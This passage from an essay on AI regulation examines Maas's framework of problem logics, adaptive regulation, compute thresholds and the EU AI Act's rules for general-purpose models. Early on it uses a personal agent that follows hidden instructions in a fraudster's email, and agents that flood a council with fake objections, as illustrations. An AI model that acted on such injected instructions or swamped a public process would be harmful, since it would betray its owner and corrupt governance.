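| Governance disruption | Agents send a council 50,000 objections to a planning application, and staff can't tell how many residents really object. | The council must accept one objection from each verified resident. |

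A legislature that thought of the agent only as a product that might malfunction would probably write only the first rule, which asks the owner to confirm purchases. That rule would not protect her bank statements, because the agent can email them without buying anything. It would not help the shops either, since the owner may have wanted every purchase.

The rules also apply at different layers. Testing against hidden instructions concerns a capability, the agent's ability to tell its owner's wishes from a stranger's. The confirmation rule concerns one application, shopping, and the competition rule addresses the combined effect of millions of purchases. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends security mechanisms, continuous monitoring and fail-safe controls for AI agents. These would help with the flight and the fraudster but do little about the commission or the failing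 shops.

### Overlap, gaps and conflict

The types overlap. The fraudster's email is a security threat because someone is attacking the owner, but it is also a safety risk because the agent may follow instructions from the wrong person. A government that treats it only as a security threat might send police after fraudsters abroad and leave the agent's flaw unfixed. Regulators can sensibly set priorities by asking which logic prevails, but they should still check the other five.

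Governance disruption overlaps with all the other problems because it is an effect on law that any of them can cause. For instance, a flood of fake evidence threatens the security of the person it incriminates and disrupts the court that has to assess it. The 2025 book treats governance disruption both as one of the six logics and as the second of its three lenses.

Whether the list is complete depends on how broadly one reads its categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository includes environmental harm and the welfare and rights of AI systems among the risks that governance documents cover least. A data centre that drains a town's water supply isn't malfunctioning or under attack, but it could count as an ethical challenge, since Hopster and Maas include environmental sustainability among the values that AI can violate. The possible suffering of an AI system could also count, if the regulator thinks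 the system has interests. Almost any problem could be classed as an ethical challenge in this way, but broadening the category makes it less useful for choosing a response.

*‘Solving for X?’* (2021), which Maas wrote with Hin-Yan Liu, one of his doctoral supervisors, observes that AI governance strategies have mostly addressed clear, discrete clusters of pre-defined problems, and calls for a "problem-finding" framework for the long term. The six logics are less open to this criticism than a list of specific dangers would be, because a new kind of fraud, for example, still fits under security. But they are still categories chosen in advance, so a regulator should be willing to record that a problem fits none of them.

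A more serious difficulty is that the logics can conflict. To make the personal agent safe, a regulator might require its provider to keep a record of every message the agent reads, so that investigators can find out what went wrong, but it might also forbid the provider to keep those messages in order to protect the owner's privacy. Better design can sometimes reduce such a conflict. For example, the provider could store the record on the owner's device and release it only after an accident.

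Other conflicts leave officials with a choice. If a powerful model could help criminals break into computers, the security logic favours limiting access to a few vetted organisations. The common-benefits logic favours wide access, so that hospitals and small firms can use the model to find their own weaknesses. Limiting access also gives more power to whoever does the vetting, which is a structural concern. The typology helps officials see what they would give up under each option, but it doesn't rank the six types. To rank them, officials would need a view of what the rules are ultimately for, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that the 2025 book declines to discuss substantive values or goals for AI regimes because these may change over time. Governments with different values can therefore use the method, but it leaves the hardest decisions to them.

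### Who would do the sorting?

The example of the personal agent shows why Rayón-Viña doubts that many public administrations have the skills and coordination to apply Maas's method. The agent's problems could involve a consumer agency, a data protection authority, a competition authority and a town council. An official at any of them could fill in most of the table in an afternoon, but few councils or consumer agencies have the technical knowledge to judge whether a provider has tested its agent well enough against hidden instructions.

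Rayón-Viña reports that the 2025 book's answer relies on governance experts and "epistemic communities", which are networks of people with an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in their field. Both can help officials apply the theory. She objects that Maas doesn't explore in detail how to build these capabilities, or who would fund and oversee this work.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* argues that frontier AI companies increasingly control the expertise that effective governance depends on, so a ministry that asks for expert help may get it from the companies it wants to regulate. The review also points out that in Maas's account, small, informal, like-minded groups settle norms, even if that fragments global governance further, and that settling norms this way takes time.

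Gaps can also exist between expert communities, as they do between government departments. The 2025 book discusses conventional, military and advanced AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that separate communities conduct much of the debate on each, though it praises Maas for trying to connect them. A dispute in early 2026 cut across these divisions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked the US Department of Defense not to use the company's general-purpose model Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Officials assessing that request would need advice on the law of war, privacy and what the model can reliably do, and would probably have to bring the experts together themselves.

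## Governing general-purpose AI without chasing each breakthrough

Even a regulator with a good reason to act and a sensible target can struggle to keep up with AI. New models appear every few weeks, staff can study only some of them, and the EU took three years to turn its proposal for an AI Act into law. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* ends with a brief review of actions that could improve four aspects of AI policy: triage, tailoring, timing and responsiveness, and design. The agency practices below illustrate these four aims but do not come from Maas.

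### Triage, tailoring and design

According to *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Maas's 2025 book suggests using sociotechnical change for triage, directing regulators' scarce attention to the most socially disruptive technologies. An agency could set up a permanent team to ask schools, hospitals and banks how people have started using AI. Suppose teachers in forty schools report that pupils now confide in a chatbot at night and have stopped confiding in their friends. The team would have found a change in how people relate to one another, which an agency studying only the latest releases would have missed if the chatbot ran on a two-year-old model.

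The six problem logics are meant for tailoring the response to the problem, which is harder when one model causes several unrelated problems. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* gives the example of a model writing children's stories, legal documents and computer code. A story may be unsuitable for its readers, a legal draft may contain invented facts, and code may have security holes. A ministry could send each problem to the body that knows most about it, as long as someone compares the results.

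Design concerns how to write a rule that will keep working. The same paper gives the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers avoided the rules by turning to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops had similar commercial advantages and possibly equal or greater risks. A rule based on the risks of the finished plant could have covered both methods.

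### When to act

David Collingridge described the basic problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and it is hard to change. The 2025 book uses this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, to discuss when regulators should act.

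A city that tries AI tutors in ten schools could cancel the contract after a term, but it would have to decide without exam results. Eight years later it might know that the tutors had made pupils worse at writing essays, but by then every school would use them and many experienced teachers would have left.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* gives a real example of each mistake. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and governments are struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction. These examples don't show which mistake is more common.

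A regulator can ease the dilemma by starting with steps that are easy to reverse. The city could require schools to report problems with the tutors and set a date for deciding whether to continue. This fits Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser's point in The Regulatory Review that lawmakers get more than one chance to regulate AI.

Maas's book is more urgent, warning that "we may not have many future chances" to get AI governance right. Which view is more convincing depends on whether the harm is reversible. A legislature can rewrite a badly drafted rule on chatbot labels next year, but it can't undo a pandemic that someone started with a model's help, so the case for acting on incomplete evidence is much stronger for preventing the pandemic.

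### A model with no single use

General-purpose AI makes regulation harder to time because a model's developer may not know what people will use it for. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, describes how this disrupted the EU's plans for the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft assumed that each system had a specific purpose, such as education or law enforcement, and set duties according to the risks of that purpose. ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, could not be put in a single category because the same model could help with a medical diagnosis, which the draft treated as high-risk, and write a poem, which it treated as low-risk.

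A rule about how AI is used may also come too late. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers set in training that make it work), anyone can copy them. A government can still punish harmful uses, but it can't recall the copies.

A rule may also bind the wrong actor. Suppose a small start-up turns a large company's model into a chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits, and a council puts it on its website. The chatbot wrongly tells a widow that she can't claim, and she loses six months of payments. A rule on public services would bind the council, which can't inspect the model. The large company could inspect it but may never have considered its use for welfare advice.

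Ordinary liability law doesn't settle the matter easily. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* explains that courts usually limit liability to harms that a defendant could have foreseen, which is why telephone makers don't answer for crimes that people plan by phone. Under the "component parts doctrine" in American product law, a supplier is liable if its component was defective, if putting it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in that work. The doctrine assumes that a court can tell the component from the product. But the start-up may have changed the model itself by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of benefits advice). A court would then have to work out who had changed what, which would make the widow's case slower and more expensive.

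Only a few companies build general-purpose AI models, and they control what they release. A rule for them could reach thousands of products at once, if lawmakers can find something worth regulating at that stage, so the paper doesn't conclude that these companies should escape responsibility.

### Capabilities as the target

One way to avoid chasing each breakthrough is to target capabilities rather than techniques, as Maas preferred in 2025. For example, a rule could cover any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, regardless of how it was built or what it is sold for. Such a rule could apply before release and would bind the company best able to test the model.

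Whether this refines the 2021 chapter or departs from it depends on how lawmakers choose the capability. The chapter is about how AI applications enable patterns of sociotechnical change, while a rule on capabilities applies before any application exists. But the virus rule still rests on what people could newly do and who would be exposed to harm, so it refines the chapter by applying the same reason for regulating at an earlier stage. A rule for every model that scores above 90% on a general reasoning test would depart from the chapter, because it would treat technical progress itself as a reason to regulate.

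In his post on his dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, Maas wrote that most of its analysis had held up after two years, though he might adapt or refine some conclusions in the book. He did not say there whether the choice of target was one of them.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* supports the chapter more than it supports the focus on capabilities. It prefers rules on function and consequences, and it treats both computing power and scores on capability tests as unreliable technical proxies. A company testing a program that sorts job applications can compare the program's predictions with known results, limit the test to job applications and expect another tester to reach the same answer. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators rely on sets of questions that often don't resemble real work. A customer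 can also change the model's behaviour afterwards by fine-tuning it or giving it different instructions. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly finds that technical tests of models are not enough on their own to deal with real-world harms.

A law can forbid a capability only if someone can establish that a model has it. This is a serious difficulty for Maas, because a developer's failure to find a capability doesn't prove that it is absent.

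The paper allows rules to target the technology itself only if regulating its uses or effects is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The virus rule would probably meet all three conditions, because punishing someone after a pandemic is a poor substitute for preventing it. A rule against models that write persuasively would probably fail, since most persuasive writing is harmless and existing law already covers fraud. The paper also suggests that filters to stop image generators from making fake nudes of real people may be justified, because the harm is immediate and the pictures are hard to remove.

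The paper proposes that regulators trace a "risk chain", the steps from a harmful intention to the harm itself, because the best step to regulate may not involve AI, even when AI could help someone make a dangerous virus. A person planning a biological attack needs an idea, genetic data, materials and a laboratory, and then has to grow, test and spread the organism. AI might shorten the early steps, but the attacker would still need materials, so a government could require suppliers to screen their customers. Regulators would have to keep checking that screening works, because AI might also reveal how to make a weapon from ingredients that nobody monitors.

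### What the EU did about general-purpose models

The AI Act's history is evidence for the other side. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament pressed for rules on general-purpose models, whatever their use. France, Germany and Italy resisted a stricter tier for the most powerful models because they wanted the Act to regulate applications, not the technology. The final Act nevertheless required every provider of a general-purpose model to supply technical documentation and summarise its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models also had to test them for serious risks, report incidents and protect them against theft.

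These rules depart from technology neutrality, but they probably made the Act more durable. Without them, it would have barely addressed the companies behind the most widely used AI systems. Naming a technology can therefore make a statute last longer, if it lets the statute cover risks that rules on uses would miss. How much protection the rules give in practice depends on enforcement.

The EU's experience supports Maas's later interest in capabilities and his criticism of regulating AI application by application, since that structure failed when ChatGPT arrived. It fits less well with the chapter's emphasis on applications, because the drafters could not have solved their problem by describing the uses more carefully. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* remains convincing about most everyday harms, such as the widow's lost benefits, where the use determines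 what went wrong. The EU's approach makes more sense for harms that are irreversible or could come from many uses.

### Thresholds that have to move

Lawmakers who regulate models need a way to decide which ones to cover. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. Schrepel describes the Act's thresholds as capability-based, but this one measures training compute, which is only an indirect measure of what the model can do.

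Compute is an attractive basis for a regulatory threshold because a company can estimate it before training begins, and a regulator can check it without having to decide what counts as intelligence. However, it can be a poor guide to danger, since the threshold could cover a large, harmless model for studying the climate and miss a small one that produces misinformation.

American export controls on supercomputers show how quickly a numerical threshold can go out of date. On criticalmaas, Maas notes that the United States revised its definition of a supercomputer six times in under a decade. The threshold rose from 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1991 to 85,000 in 2001, an increase of about 436-fold. At a steady rate, that is a doubling roughly every fourteen months. An AI Act threshold that rose at the same pace would reach about 4.4 × 10²⁷ operations by 2034.

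The six revisions show that a government can update a technical threshold repeatedly if it has the authority and the staff. One could take them as proof that the number was always wrong or that officials could keep correcting it. The figures alone don't show which reading is right, because they don't measure whether the controls kept useful machines from military rivals.

AI thresholds may be harder to update because they might have to go down. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that the right level depends partly on the efficiency of algorithms, the price of computing, and how well society can defend itself. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ operations today and the compute needed for it halves every year, in three years a developer could produce it with about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would bring that developer back under the rules,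 but it would also cover many universities and start-ups that can't easily afford to comply. If society's defences had improved in the meantime, it might be better to leave the threshold alone or raise it.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require the legislature to pass a new statute. This makes the rule faster to correct but gives officials more power over whom the law covers. As a check, they should use Maas's framework and ask, before changing the threshold, what people can now do with models above and below it.

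### Rules built to change

Schrepel wants rules that are easier to change so that they can keep up with AI. He rejects "future-proof" regulation, which tries to stay correct whatever happens, in favour of "future-responsive" or adaptive regulation. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* argues that materials can be waterproof because water always follows the same physical laws, but AI changes in ways that break the assumptions behind the rules.

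Schrepel assesses how adaptive a law is by looking for four features:

- ways to observe how the law performs in practice
- triggers that determine when an observation should lead to a change
- clear procedures for making the change
- institutions that learn from the results

Maas applies this test to eight EU digital laws passed between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act. The laws contain many adaptive elements, such as delegated acts and regular reviews, but he finds that these are still based on the assumption that technology will develop fairly predictably.

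His most useful distinction is between updating the details of a sound framework and replacing a framework whose basic assumption has failed. The supercomputer revisions were updates, because officials kept the same measure and raised the number. The EU's rules for general-purpose models replaced the assumption that every AI system has an intended purpose. Schrepel thinks the EU managed this only because it had not yet adopted the Act when ChatGPT appeared. That may be too pessimistic, since the EU added the nudification ban after adopting the Act, but adding a ban is much easier than changing how a statute classifies AI.

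Schrepel acknowledges that adaptive regulation has drawbacks. Companies and citizens need to know what the law requires, and an authority that can change its rules at will may use them arbitrarily. A hospital that has spent a year preparing to comply with one rule won't want it replaced in January. He proposes limiting how and when the rules can change.

A regulator could use both Maas's and Schrepel's answers to this problem, though they differ. Maas helps regulators decide what to observe, such as pupils confiding in chatbots, while Schrepel asks whether the law provides for any response to what they find. Reviewing a law every six months would not help much if regulators considered only benchmark scores, because they would be updating it quickly in response to the wrong evidence.

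### Who "we" are

All of this assumes an authority that is able and willing to act. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore challenges that assumption in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, his review of the 2025 book. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, and Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of the word. In his view, the word hides the fact that states, international institutions and technology companies hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use it for a common end.

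Chesterman's main evidence is that a few companies in a few countries control the computing power, cloud services and development behind the most advanced AI. These companies decide what to build, how fast to build it and when to release it. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, United Nations members committed to making their digital laws comply with human rights law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Rayón-Viña makes a similar criticism, that Maas says too little about who gains and loses from each reform, or why those who benefit from secrecy and speed would accept limits.

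The objection applies to each of the four lessons. An agency can't do triage well if companies won't tell it what their models can do. It also can't fully control timing when a company chooses the release date.

Maas has a reasonable reply, most of which he gives on criticalmaas. He argues that governance can be effective without a worldwide treaty, that the political conditions for regulating technology have often changed suddenly, and that many of the book's ideas also apply to national law. A government that already has power over AI companies can therefore use his framework without waiting for a global "we". Chesterman accepts that some states have a great deal of power, and cites American export controls on advanced chips. The concentration he describes could help such a government, because a few developers are easier to inspect than many.

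But a government that has the power to regulate may choose not to use it. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of certain advanced models, and the Trump administration then declined to enforce them. Maas's reply is also much weaker for countries with small markets and no major AI developer. The government of such a country could use his questions to work out exactly which capability it is worried about and why, but a developer could still withdraw its product or ignore the government's request.
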